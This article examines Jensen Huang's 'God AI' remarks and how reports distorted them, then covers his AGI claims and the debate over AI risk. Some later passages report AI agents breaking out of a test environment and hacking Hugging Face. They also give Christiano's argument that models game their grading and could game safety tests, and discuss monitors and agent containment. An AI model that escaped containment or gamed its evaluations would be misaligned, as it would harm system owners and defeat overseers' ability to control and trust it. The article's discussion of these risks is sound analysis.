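# Jensen Huang's "god AI": his definition, his timescale and the forecasts of other AI leaders

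## What Huang said on No Priors, and what reports added

"God AI" is the name that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, uses for a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would understand human language, biology, chemistry and physics supremely well. He described it in an interview with the podcast No Priors, released on 8 January 2026. He expected such an AI to exist "someday", on a timescale that he called "biblical" and then "galactic", and he saw no researcher with a reasonable ability to build it. The exchange took about two minutes of the 76-minute interview. Several technology sites that reported it added dates, wishes and, in one case, a quotation that did not come from Huang.

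Huang has led Nvidia since its founding in 1993, according to the speaker's biography in Webex's *The AI Factory*. The company became known for the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that draws the images in video games by doing many small calculations at once. This ability also makes GPUs well suited to training AI models. In September 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed "as fast as we ..."* described Nvidia as the world's largest chipmaker. Huang's opinions about where AI is going therefore get a lot of attention, and some suspicion. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* opened its report of the interview by noting that Nvidia gains if the whole world commits fully to AI.

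The hosts, Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, both invest in startups. No Priors describes Guo as the founder of Conviction, an investment firm for companies that build AI software, and Gil as an entrepreneur who has invested in more than 40 companies now worth at least $1 billion each. The conversation was friendly. At one point Gil repeated a friend's remark that "doomers", people who warn that AI may end in catastrophe, sound smart at dinner parties while optimists move humanity forward. Neither host pressed Huang to say how many years away God AI might be, or asked how anybody would recognise it.

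Discussions of future AI usually use two other terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it, so a claim that AGI is near or already here depends on the speaker's definition. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes one attempt to address this, a 2023 proposal by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind that sets out six levels, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", and grades narrow systems separately from general ones. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans, either in nearly every field (general superintelligence) or in a single one (narrow). The website Keep the Future Human defines the general kind as AI capable of intellectual feats beyond any person or group of people.

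Huang uses "god AI" to mean something closer to general superintelligence than to AGI. He plainly distinguishes it from AGI, since by September 2026 he had declared AGI's arrival twice in one year, as TechSpot reported in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

### The exchange, in order

The fullest text of the interview is a rough, software-generated transcript on Hopper, a podcast site, of No Priors' *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026). At the start, a host greets "Vincent", where the host must have said "Jensen". In the passage on God AI, "to understand" appears as "hunter understand" and "God AI" appears once as "got AI". The software also tends to drop the first few words after a change of speaker, so Huang's answer starts in the middle of a sentence. The missing words appear in PC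 Gamer and in Windows Central's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang says "God AI" could exist someday*, which both quote Huang as beginning with "I guess someday".

Guo prompted Huang's answer while they were discussing open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and adapt, and whether the United States should worry that Chinese companies make good ones. She raised what she called the counternarrative, that a single dominant company will own "one model that does it all" and that America must not let this "crown jewel" go to other countries or foreign firms. She then summarized Huang's own position as she understood it, which was that a country's advantage lies in the whole stack of AI technology, from energy and chips up to applications, and in a wide variety of uses. Guo never mentions God AI in the transcript, and Huang introduced the phrase himself.

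Huang said he guessed that "someday we will have God AI". The transcript attributes the next question, "When is that day?", to Huang, but its speaker labels are wrong often enough that Guo may have asked it. Huang then said, "That someday is probably on biblical scales," and immediately changed this to "galactic scales".

The subject of that sentence is "someday", so the scales refer to time. Windows Central's opening line described a God AI "that exists on biblical or galactic scales", as if Huang had been talking about its size.

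Huang went on to say that jumping from today's AI to God AI does not help anyone. He did not think that any company "practically believes they're anywhere near God AI", a claim about companies' beliefs that their public statements can support or contradict. He also saw no researchers "having any reasonable ability to create God AI", which is his own judgement about the state of the science.

He then defined God AI as AI that could understand human language and the "languages" of the genome, molecules, proteins, amino acids and physics, "all supremely well." "That God AI just doesn't exist," he concluded. PC Gamer has the same sentence, while Windows Central has "simply" in place of "just". The meaning is the same, but the quotations in these reports are transcriptions, so their wording can differ.

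"Language" in this list has a technical background. Minutes earlier, Huang had complained that people think of AI as a chatbot, when machines can also learn biological, chemical and physical information, and had remarked that proteins "don't understand English". A model can learn from anything a programmer can write as a sequence, such as the letters of DNA or the chain of amino acids in a protein. A model trained on many such sequences learns to predict the missing or following pieces, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word.

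The list is a loose definition. A protein is a chain of amino acids, the genome holds the recipes for those chains, and all of these are molecules, so the six items cover fewer than six separate fields. Huang also left out financial and healthcare information, which he had mentioned in the earlier passage. He seems to have been listing examples, and he gave no measure of "supremely well". It could mean better than the best specialist or as good as nature allows, and nothing in the interview shows which he meant. A system might meet the first standard but not the second.

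Huang also did not quite say that God AI has to be a single trained model. That idea came from Guo's question. When Huang used the word "monolithic" a little later, he applied it to a gigantic company, country or nation state "that has God AI". PC Gamer explained God AI as "one monolithic model that does everything". This is the natural reading in context, because Huang was answering a question about such a model, but it is still an inference. He did not say whether a general model connected to a set of scientific tools would count.

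Huang went on to say that many industries need AI now and that nobody has to wait for God AI to make progress. He was "fairly certain" that God AI is "not showing up next week", and said it would not show up next year either, but the world still has to move forward "next week, next year, next decade". He called the idea of one country or company having God AI unhelpful and too extreme. If people took it seriously, he said, they might as well stop everything, governments included, because God AI would be smart enough to work around any policy.

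That last remark is part of Huang's case that the idea makes a poor basis for policy, and it also extends the concept. The list of six languages concerns what the AI understands. An AI that gets around whatever governments decide must also have aims, either its own or those of someone it serves, and be able to act on them.

The phrase came up twice more in the interview, again with looser meanings. Gil listed the notion that God AI would solve every problem among the extreme claims of 2025. Later, Huang brought up a prediction that he attributed to "a lot of people": God AI will become so good that "wrapper" companies, which build their products around somebody else's model, will all be obsolete. He thought this missed the point. In that prediction, God AI means little more than a much better general model and does not involve amino acids. Of all these uses, only the one with the six languages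 comes with anything like a definition. It is also the one to which Huang attached a timescale, so it is the fair one to hold him to.

### What "next year" means

Huang gave two dates that somebody could check, next week and next year. The second depends on when he was speaking.

No recording date is public, but the evidence fits a recording in the middle or second half of December 2025. The conversation starts with "Happy Hanukkah", "Merry Christmas" and a reference to the new year "coming up". Hanukkah in 2025 ran from the evening of 14 December to 22 December. No Priors released its previous episode on 19 December and nothing more until Huang's. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang wants the AI doom and gloom to stop* places the interview before Huang presented Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform at CES 2026, the January electronics show in Las Vegas. That is consistent with the interview,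 in which Rubin is still "just around the corner".

Counted from then, "next year" is 2026, though someone who heard the episode on its release day, 8 January, would naturally have taken it to mean 2027. The interview supports 2026. When Gil asked Huang what he expected of 2026, Huang replied that "next year" would be better for relations between the United States and China, and the hosts ended by looking forward to another talk at the end of "next year". The checkable claim is therefore that no God AI will exist by 31 December 2026, or by the end of 2027 on the later reading.

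Ruling out the following twelve months is a weak claim from somebody who has just said "galactic", and "fairly certain" about next week is a joke. The interesting part of Huang's forecast is "biblical scales", which nobody can check. Taken literally, "biblical" and "galactic" are very different timescales. The events of the Bible span a few thousand years, while the Sun takes more than 200 million to go once around the Milky Way. Huang moved straight from one to the other, which is a good reason to treat neither as a number. He conveyed a very long wait, longer than any company or government plans for, but named no year and offered no probability.

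Business Insider, whose report set off much of the coverage, asked Nvidia about Huang's interview, but a spokesperson declined to elaborate, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026).

### How the reports changed it

Most outlets focused on another part of the interview, in which Huang said that well-respected people had done "a lot of damage" with talk of the end of the world. They treated god AI as a secondary detail, which may explain why so many of them reported it carelessly.

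The most important addition is in Windows Central's first paragraph, which has Huang admitting that God AI is nowhere near reality, "not next week, not next year, not even this decade". Huang said the first two phrases, but the reporter added the third. It probably came from a longer quotation further down the article, where the only decade Huang mentioned is the "next decade", in which the world has to keep moving forward. The added phrase is a reasonable inference from "biblical scales", but Huang did not commit to it. This matters because several leaders of AI companies have forecast AI beyond human experts before 2030. "Not this decade" would be a dated forecast to set directly against theirs, while what Huang said is vaguer and harder to prove wrong.

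Cryptopolitan's *Nvidia's CEO predicts 'God AI' is on the way* (2026), published on 18 January, misstates Huang's timescale in both directions. The headline suggests that God AI will arrive soon. The article, which the crypto exchange MEXC (2026) reposted in full, correctly says that Huang considers the technology well out of reach, but it ends by placing it, on "the executive's timeframe", far beyond the lifetime of the present generation, "if at all". Huang did not mention lifetimes, and "if at all" contradicts the first thing he said, that he guessed we *will* have God AI someday. The article shares several unrelated asides with Windows Central's, including Joe Rogan's opinion that Jesus would return as an AI and a warning from Bill Gates about bioterrorism, so one of the two writers had very likely read the other.

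The Tom's Hardware headline *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth* attributes the word "myth" to Huang, but none of the quotations from him contains it. The word comes from the podcast's chapter list, where No Priors titled the section beginning at 21:52 "The Myth of 'God AI' and Monolithic Models". Calling god AI a myth means denying that it will ever exist, but Huang had said that it would.

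Tom's Hardware made a second error. It quoted Huang as saying that the idea of a monolithic, gigantic company, country or nation state is "super unhelpful", and concluded that he does not want a god-level AI to exist. The quotation leaves out the words "that has God AI". With them included, Huang is calling a scenario unhelpful to people who have to make decisions today. He was not saying whether he would like God AI to be built some day. The transcript has a stray "To" where Tom's Hardware has "super", but that looks like a mishearing, and "super" may well be right.

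TechRadar's *'Don't be a doomer'*, which credits Tom's Hardware as its source, repeated the conclusion as something Huang had "made clear". Its headline put "Don't be a doomer" in quotation marks, but those words are not in the transcript. The article also presented Huang's description of robots as "AI immigrants" as if it were part of these remarks, although Tom's Hardware had specified that he used the phrase on another occasion.

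Some reports expanded the definition. Geo News' *What is God AI* defines the phrase, "in AI terminology", as an intelligence that masters language, biology, physics "and numerous other domains". The phrase was improvised and is not an established term. Huang listed six things for God AI to master, and the "numerous other domains" are an addition. Hopper's summary of the episode also goes beyond his list, with God AI mastering "all forms of information". The difference matters to anybody comparing his God AI with existing models, because they can check how far current systems have got with six things but not with all information or all knowledge.

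Geo News also wrongly attributes to Huang a warning that AI is potentially "more dangerous than nukes". The words are Elon Musk's, from a post on Twitter in August 2014. Huang says nothing of the kind in the interview, and such a warning would be odd given his complaint there that talk of doom scares people away from investing in AI.

Insider Gaming's *Nvidia CEO Says AI "Doomer Narrative" Is "Hurtful" To The Industry* made only a small error by comparison when it wrote that Huang "was asked about" God AI. Huang brought up the term himself, choosing a grand and slightly ridiculous label for a position he was about to reject. The error matters somewhat to how we read him, because it implies that someone else took the idea seriously enough to ask about it.

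### "God-like" AI before Huang

People had been comparing AI with gods for years before Huang did, sometimes in admiration. After losing to DeepMind's Go program in 2017, the champion Ke Jie said that it had played rather like a human the year before but had now become "like a god of Go".

That remark appears in *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (Hogarth, 2023), the essay that did most to attach the word to AI in general. Ian Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI startups, including Anthropic, and co-wrote the State of AI report, an annual survey of the field. The Financial Times ran the essay in April 2023, and Longreads (2023) recommended it on 14 April as insightful and terrifying. The essay begins at a dinner in London, where Hogarth asked a prominent researcher how far away AGI was and heard that it was possible "from now onwards". He added that other estimates at the time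 ranged from a decade to half a century or more.

Hogarth thought that "a three-letter acronym" could not convey the enormity of AGI, so he said he would call it God-like AI instead. Al-Sibai, in *Machine Learning Investor Warns AI Is Becoming Like a God*, quoted his definition of God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops autonomously, understands its environment without supervision, and can transform the world around it. This definition treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, but Hogarth was not consistent. Later in the essay, he wrote that much of the argument over regulation comes down to whether AGI, when it arrives, will be "God-like or merely 'human level'", which makes God-like AI the more advanced of two levels of AGI.

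He meant the phrase as a warning. He proposed that governments treat God-like systems as they treat experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and confine the work to a single highly secure facility that he called the Island. Narrowly useful AI would instead go through something like the approval process for new drugs.

The essay also records the first objections. Timnit Gebru, a researcher who studies the harms of existing AI, had founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, which dismissed God-like AI as "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. Gebru herself advised developers to build well-scoped, well-defined systems and said, "Don't attempt to build a God." Huang has little in common with Gebru on regulation, but his view on this point ended up fairly close to hers.

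By the summer of 2025, people who dismissed the fear behind the phrase were using it too. David Sacks, a technology investor, was then the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that he declared on X on 9 August that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". The economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced the full post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025). According to Sacks, the doomers had expected the leading model to use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly achieve "a godlike superintelligence".

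Sacks saw the reverse happening. The leading models scored about the same on benchmarks. Companies kept overtaking one another with each release, which he thought could not happen if one of them had taken off. The models were also becoming more specialised, in coding, mathematics or personality, "as opposed to one model becoming all-knowing". He expected general models and specialised applications to divide the work between them, but he acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

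Huang's remarks four months later closely resembled Sacks's. Both men rejected the idea of a single all-powerful model, blamed doomers for it, and saw a market of many specialised products instead. Nothing shows that Huang borrowed from Sacks, and by then the argument was common enough among people who opposed heavier regulation. But the two men meant different things by godlike AI. Sacks was arguing against a fast take-off, which concerns speed and one company's lead over the rest, and his evidence was the state of the market in August 2025. Hogarth had worried about autonomy. Huang's list includes neither speed nor autonomy, and apart from the aside about governments, he defines God AI entirely by how much it understands. A system could fully meet that definition, and read genomes and physics data better than any living scientist, but still do nothing until a person gave it a question.

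## Huang's case that god AI is remote and a poor basis for policy

In his two minutes on God AI, Huang mostly asserted that it is far away. He gave his reasons elsewhere in the interview, in answers about open source, the price of computing and the prospects of startups, but never assembled them himself. They form two arguments, one that a single all-knowing AI is remote and another that governments should not plan for it. These need separate treatment because God AI could be very remote and still be worth planning for.

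### Many models instead of one

What Huang told No Priors supports the following argument for remoteness:

1. AI is a "system of models" for many kinds of information. Proteins do not understand English, so a model's skill with English does not automatically extend to them.
2. Developers specialise for the same reason that people do, which is that nobody has time to learn everything equally well. A company that concentrates on one field can become superhuman in it.
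3. The cost of AI falls "well more than 10x every single year". A company that is six months or a year behind can therefore stay close, and no single owner pulls away.
4. Industries need useful AI now and have no reason to wait for anything grander.
5. The field is therefore heading towards many capable models with many owners, and away from one model that masters everything.

Huang never stated the conclusion in quite this form, but it is the best reading of how his answers fit together.

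"System of models" is a fair description of AI at the end of 2025. Huang was proud of the "routers" that developers had put in front of their models to send a question off for more research when confidence in the answer is low. But a system of models could itself be God AI. Huang left open whether a general model connected to a protein model and a physics model would meet his definition. If it would, the premise describes how somebody might build God AI but isn't evidence of how long it will take.

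Huang gave a better reason to think god AI is remote, though he did not present it as one. Biology and chemistry have much less data than human language does, and a model cannot learn a "language" from too few examples. He said the real breakthrough would come with foundation models (large models that others can adapt) for proteins and cells. The shortage of data is the clearest obstacle he named, but he expected the industry to overcome it soon. He mentioned it while explaining why digital biology was about to have its "ChatGPT moment", with synthetic data filling the gaps.

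The comparison with human specialists is weaker than it sounds. People specialise because life is short and nobody can copy a surgeon's skill into an accountant. A developer can train one model on both surgery and accountancy, limited by money, data and computing power. Huang's commercial point is more convincing. He said a developer no longer has to "boil the entire ocean", because a model that leads in one niche is valuable even if it is mediocre elsewhere. That explains why most companies will not try to build God AI, but it does not rule out a very rich company being able to.

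But when discussing robots, Huang predicted that AIs would become general purpose, able to control a car, a robot arm or an excavator much as one person can. He also marvelled at how fast innovations in one sector spread to all the others. He reconciled this with specialisation by imagining a general core that works perhaps 99% of the time, which a company such as Caterpillar then makes reliable enough for heavy machinery. Under this arrangement, the specialists do well, but the core also keeps getting more general.

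### What falling costs do and do not show

Huang's case depends mostly on his claim about costs. Under Moore's law, chip performance doubled every year and a half, which amounted to about a hundredfold gain in a decade. He estimated that AI hardware would improve 100,000 to a million times over the same period. With better algorithms and models as well, he said he would not be surprised if the cost of generating tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, fell a billionfold.

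These figures come from conversation and do not quite agree. A billionfold fall in ten years is about eightfold a year, which is less than "well more than 10x". A gain of 100,000 to a million times over the same period is three or four times a year, although Huang had just said five to ten. The direction is clear, though. Gil mentioned an analysis by someone on his team, which found that the price of GPT-4-level output fell more than a hundredfold in 2024.

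It is less clear that falling costs keep followers close. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a model and costs then fall tenfold. A year later a follower can match that model for $100 million, but the leader can spend another $1 billion and get ten times as much as before, so the follower is still a year behind. Gil raised roughly this objection, that the largest companies will scale up by 10 or 100 times and the others will be unable to keep up.

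Huang had two answers. The first was the "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of a model processes each token, which had let developers make models ten times larger without ten times the computation. The second was that laboratories learn from each other, and he called a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek probably the most important one that most Silicon Valley researchers had read in the last couple of years. Both are decent reasons to expect the gap to stay short. He admitted that training costs were falling less steeply than the cost of running a model, and a leader spends on training to get ahead.

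A short gap is also reassuring only if little can happen during it. With recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, a leader might gain more in six months than its followers could copy. Huang did not discuss that possibility with Guo and Gil.

A bigger problem is that falling costs are evidence against a long wait as well as against a monopoly. If computation becomes a billion times cheaper in ten years, projects that no company can afford today will become cheap well within one working life. It is strange to expect that and also put God AI on a "biblical" scale. Huang could reply that cheap computation does not supply missing data or ideas, and he did say that he saw no researchers with a reasonable ability to build God AI. But then his case for a long wait depends on the missing science, which he discussed in only one sentence.

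Industries do need AI now, and that is a good reason for a hospital to buy a model that reads scans, but it has no bearing on when anyone will build something better. Huang's case that the most powerful AI is extremely far away is much weaker than his respectable case that many companies will own powerful AI.

### The policy argument

Huang gives two reasons not to base policy on God AI. He said it could work around any policy, which would make planning for it self-defeating. He also argued that rules driven by fear would do harm in the meantime, because startups, universities and hundred-year-old industrial companies all rely on open models that they can adapt to their own work. Without those models, he said, they would be "suffocated". He advised policymakers not to forget open source, whatever they decide.

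The first part of Huang's argument works only if governments wait until God AI exists. Before that, they would be regulating ordinary companies with offices, chip orders and electricity bills. If a technology will be impossible to govern once it is built, that may be a reason to act earlier, which is roughly why Ian Hogarth wanted to confine the most dangerous work to his "Island". Huang can resist this conclusion only by insisting on his timescale, since rules written centuries too early would probably be useless. His policy argument therefore depends on his forecast, which contains no number.

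It also leaves out everything between a chatbot and an AI that outwits every government. In 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) describes the incident as a main topic of a later interview with Huang. The attack required skill at breaking into computers but no knowledge of amino acids, so it could happen while an all-knowing AI was still remote.

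The second part of his case is stronger. Small companies usually cope worse with regulation than large ones, and the laboratories that ask for rules can afford lawyers. But how much a rule hurts small companies depends on what it requires. A ban on releasing large open models would hurt the people Huang was worried about, while an outside audit of the few laboratories that train the largest models would barely affect those people. By September, Huang supported such audits.

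### Danger without a god

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued the opposing case at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He reasoned that developers train models to get high scores, which is different from helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. If that continues, a model could also game the tests its developers use to decide whether it is safe. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

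This argument does not depend on god AI. To take over, an AI would need aims of some kind and enough skill to defeat the people trying to stop it, but it could be very bad at reading genomes. Christiano could therefore be right about the danger even if Huang is completely right about his six languages. That does not make Christiano's forecast correct. It is stated as "high" rather than as a number, and cheating on a test is a long way from taking control of the world.

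Huang gave his fullest answers to warnings of this kind two months earlier, so he was not replying to Christiano. The New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein interviewed him at Nvidia's headquarters for an episode released on 23 September. According to Dina, Huang treated the Hugging Face hack as two engineering failures. One was in containment, because testers have to isolate their agents properly. The other was in alignment, which he described as telling software which ways of reaching its goal are off limits. 董 writes in *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, a Chinese report on the interview, that Huang regards AI as software with an objective but no will of its own.

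Huang said that a company that has lost control of its AI should follow the rule "Don't ship the product." TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* also quotes him on laboratories that might have no way to contain their experiments. "I think the answer is that we have to shut the labs down," he said, because the harm to humanity would be too great. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI laboratories put 80% into capability. He expected the laboratories to reverse that balance. 冷眸 (2026), in *黄仁勋最新访谈* for the Chinese site Huxiu, reported that he also wanted the United States and China to work together on safety, because unsafe AI from either would hurt everyone.

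This position is much closer to the views of the people he calls doomers than his headlines suggest. Huang and Christiano could both accept that laboratories that cannot control their AI should stop, but they disagree about whether the laboratories can control it.

"Don't ship" works only if somebody knows that the product is unsafe. Klein asked what happens when the laboratories cannot tell, and more verification is only a partial answer. Engineers can check a chip against a specification, but nobody has a complete specification for a general AI. If models learn to game their tests, more testing of the same sort may produce false confidence. The Hugging Face hack also happened during testing, before there was any product to hold back, though Huang's demand for better containment does address that.

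In January he had suggested another safeguard, telling No Priors that as AI gets cheaper, millions of AIs will be able to monitor each one, like having police on every corner. This could help a good deal, but it would help less if developers trained the monitoring AIs in the same way as the AI being watched, because the monitors might all miss the same problems.

Klein also brought up competition. More than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter saying that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang disagreed. "These are companies with agency," he said, and he did not believe Americans were pushing them to launch untested products. He also said it was new to him that company heads would want exemptions from competition and liability rules in order to slow down.

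Huang is right that a company can decide not to release something, and that it should answer for any damage if it does release it. But the employees were describing a problem that no company can solve alone. A laboratory that holds back does not stop its rivals, and an agreement among laboratories to hold back may break competition law. TechSpot reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were facing an antitrust lawsuit over an agreement to slow AI development. Telling each company to use its own judgement does not solve this problem, which is one reason Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for legislation.

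Klein also raised recursive self-improvement, and asked whether it takes AI beyond the reach of ordinary software engineering. On a related point, 董 reports Huang as saying that Nvidia's computing power would never go to systems that leave humans out of the evaluation. If he meant that Nvidia would refuse to supply customers who build such systems, this would be a far stronger restriction than any he had proposed to governments, but he may only have meant Nvidia's own systems.

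### From "very sensible things" to "0%"

Huang's language about the risk hardened during 2026, while his practical advice changed less. In the No Priors interview he had complained at length about doomers, but he also said it was too simplistic to call everything they say irrelevant. "A lot of very sensible things are being said," he added. He objected to the balance, because he thought that if 90% of the messages are about the end of the world, people will be too scared to invest in the technology that makes AI safer.

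By the spring, Huang was criticising the people giving the warnings. *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’* (Ma, 2026) reported on 2 May that he had called it "ridiculous" to frighten people with claims that AI threatens humanity's existence, will destroy democracy or will eliminate half of entry-level jobs. He said such claims come from "people who are like me, CEOs", who adopt "a God complex" and soon believe that they know everything. In the same interview, he accepted that people who warn of an apocalypse are trying to be helpful and that arguing for guard rails is important.

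In July he told Axios, in *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, that the end of humanity was "complete nonsense". He wanted Washington to stop letting "science fiction" influence policy and to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. At a G20 event in early September, he argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" instead of "hypothetical, theoretical harm". This repeats his January policy argument without mentioning God AI, and it has the same weakness, because a government that waits for an actual harm before regulating must be confident it can recover from the first one.

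In between, Huang made his most cautious remark of the summer. President Trump phoned him on stage at the All-In Summit to call fears about AI a hoax. Huang did not adopt the word, and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt that they were out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, considered this the opposite of his position in a CBS News interview a few weeks later, when he wanted the industry to go as fast as it could "irrespective of anyone else".

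The two positions are not quite opposites, since the advice to pause applied only to companies that had lost control. Huang also told CBS News that the industry should go as fast as it can, "but not faster than we should", according to Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI*. It is difficult to know when a company has lost control, and Huang left that judgement to the companies themselves.

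In the most quoted line from the CBS interview, Huang said of 2030, "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world." This is narrower than a claim that AI is safe, as it covers only about four years and the very worst outcome. Taken literally, though, 0% means impossible, and Huang offered no reasoning that could support it. When Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance of societal destruction, Huang objected that it was not grounded in science or research, an objection that also applies to his own figure. Christiano's three years end in November 2029, so his forecast and Huang's conflict sharply over nearly the same period, although a takeover would not have to be the end of the world.

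On 23 September, Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions* that Huang had complained that predictions of doom "are hurtful". A day later, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'* that he had called existential fears a distraction. Yet on 28 September, Hong writes, Nvidia launched software for keeping AI agents from exceeding their authority. One part isolates the agents from files, networks and passwords, and another runs on separate hardware and can stop an agent that tries to escape. In the press release, Huang said that society would realise AI's potential only "if we solve AI safety".

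Huang made all of these statements as Nvidia's chief executive, a post he no longer holds. On 12 November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*), Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. The announcement followed the board's decision to investigate his relationship with a technology executive. Six days later, Euronews' *Nvidia beats forecasts and rules out Huang’s return as CEO* (2026) reported that the company had ruled out his return to the post.

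### Who gains from which forecast

Nvidia has a large financial interest in fast AI development. In its third fiscal quarter of 2027, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion, about 93%, came from data centres. Rules that slowed data-centre construction would hurt it directly. Nvidia also bought Hugging Face in 2026, for about $12 billion according to 董, so it now has a stake in the open models that Huang defends. A chip seller also does better when thousands of companies train their own models than when a single giant customer dominates the market and can bargain over the price.

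Still, the wish to sell chips doesn't fully explain Huang's belief that God AI is distant. A salesman could also say that it is two years away and that every country should start buying. Safety can help Nvidia's sales too. Hong points out that protection against rogue agents would increase demand for chips, and Huang told Klein that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, seems about right in his comment to Axios (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*) that Huang was "talking his own book" but was also a genuine techno-optimist.

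Huang makes a similar accusation against his opponents. He told No Priors that chief executives who ask governments to regulate other companies are "deeply conflicted", although he would not guess at their exact motives. He has a point, since expensive rules could protect the leading laboratories from startups. In September he went further, suggesting at a Goldman Sachs conference that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear because it had products to launch. He asked, "what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Nvidia launched its own agent security software later that month. Huang also told No Priors that he spends a lot of time on export controls, which determine where Nvidia may sell its chips. He was lobbying about rules for his own company rather than for others, but he still had an interest in the outcome.

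The accusation fits some of the people he was arguing with better than others. Hinton does not run an AI company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic when he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and he insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. When Klein asked Huang what would follow if the laboratories' staff sincerely believed their own warnings, Huang said he could speak only about his own beliefs.

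## Huang's statements that AGI has arrived

Huang never gave a date for god AI, but he has given dates for AGI since at least 2023. In less than three years, he went from saying AGI was about five years away to saying it had arrived. His definition of AGI changed during that time, so the meaning of each statement depends on the definition he was using when he made it.

### Five years away

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in November 2023, Huang said AGI would exist within five years if it means software that can take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and deliver results "fairly competitive to a normal human". That five-year period ends in late 2028. Fox Business' *Tech CEO's ambitious 5-year timeline for 'competitive' AI comes with caveats* has the full quotation.

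This is a modest standard, because a normal human is not an expert and passing a test is easier than doing a job. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Fox Business that skill at specific tasks is not the same as AGI, which requires reasoning and solving problems as people do. Huang acknowledged at the same event that "we can't reason yet," according to Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years*. When the interviewer asked how long that would take, he answered, "We'll see." He was willing to give a date for AGI but not for reasoning, which shows how low his standard for AGI was.

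He repeated the forecast in March 2024 at an economic forum at Stanford University, but extended it from "a whole bunch" of tests to all of them. Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI could pass most human tests* quotes him imagining a list of "every single test that you can possibly imagine" being given to the computer industry, and guessing that in five years AI would "do well on every single one". *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang*, an account by SIEPR, the Stanford institute that hosted the event, reports his examples. He said AI could already pass legal bar exams and would go on to pass highly specialised medical licensing exams. The new deadline was early 2029, only a few months later than the previous one.

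Huang was not sure that an AI that passed every test could mimic the human mind. For true AGI, he said, "you need to know what the definition of success is." He therefore began both forecasts with an "if". iTnews Asia's *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* kept this condition by reporting that AGI could arrive "by some definitions", but the Hermiston Herald headline omitted it.

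### A company worth a billion dollars

Two years later, in March 2026, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed his own definition of AGI to Huang, admitting that it was perhaps "ridiculous". The AI would have to be able to do essentially Huang's job, by starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. This would involve innovating, finding customers, selling to them and managing a team of agents and people. Fridman asked whether such an AI was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away.

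"I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* contains his reasoning. "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever," he told Fridman. An AI agent might create a simple web service that "a few billion people" used for 50 cents, and the business might close soon afterwards. Huang pointed out that the internet boom had produced many such companies, and that most of their websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now build. He was thinking of OpenClaw, a very popular open-source agent at the time, which appears in the transcript as "Open-Claude".

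The arithmetic is correct, since three billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in $1.5 billion. But Huang's answer relied on a loophole in the question, because a novelty app that disappears after a couple of months needs very little of what Fridman listed. It is also a stretch to call the company behind such an app successful. Huang claimed only that such a company was "possible" and "not out of the question", which is weak support for saying that AGI has been achieved.

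An agent's app may also become a hit by chance if enough people tell their agents to make money. Huang more or less granted this when he said that he could not have predicted any of the internet companies he had in mind. One such success among a vast number of attempts would not show that an agent can build a business on purpose.

A minute later he said, "Now, the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is ..." Fridman's definition had started with an AI that could do Huang's job, running Nvidia, so Huang thought AI had no chance of passing that part of the test. Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* treated the remark as a partial retreat. It was more of a clarification, because Huang had been describing a small, short-lived company from the start. The article also reported that he meant AI that could run an entire multi-trillion-dollar company, which he had ruled out.

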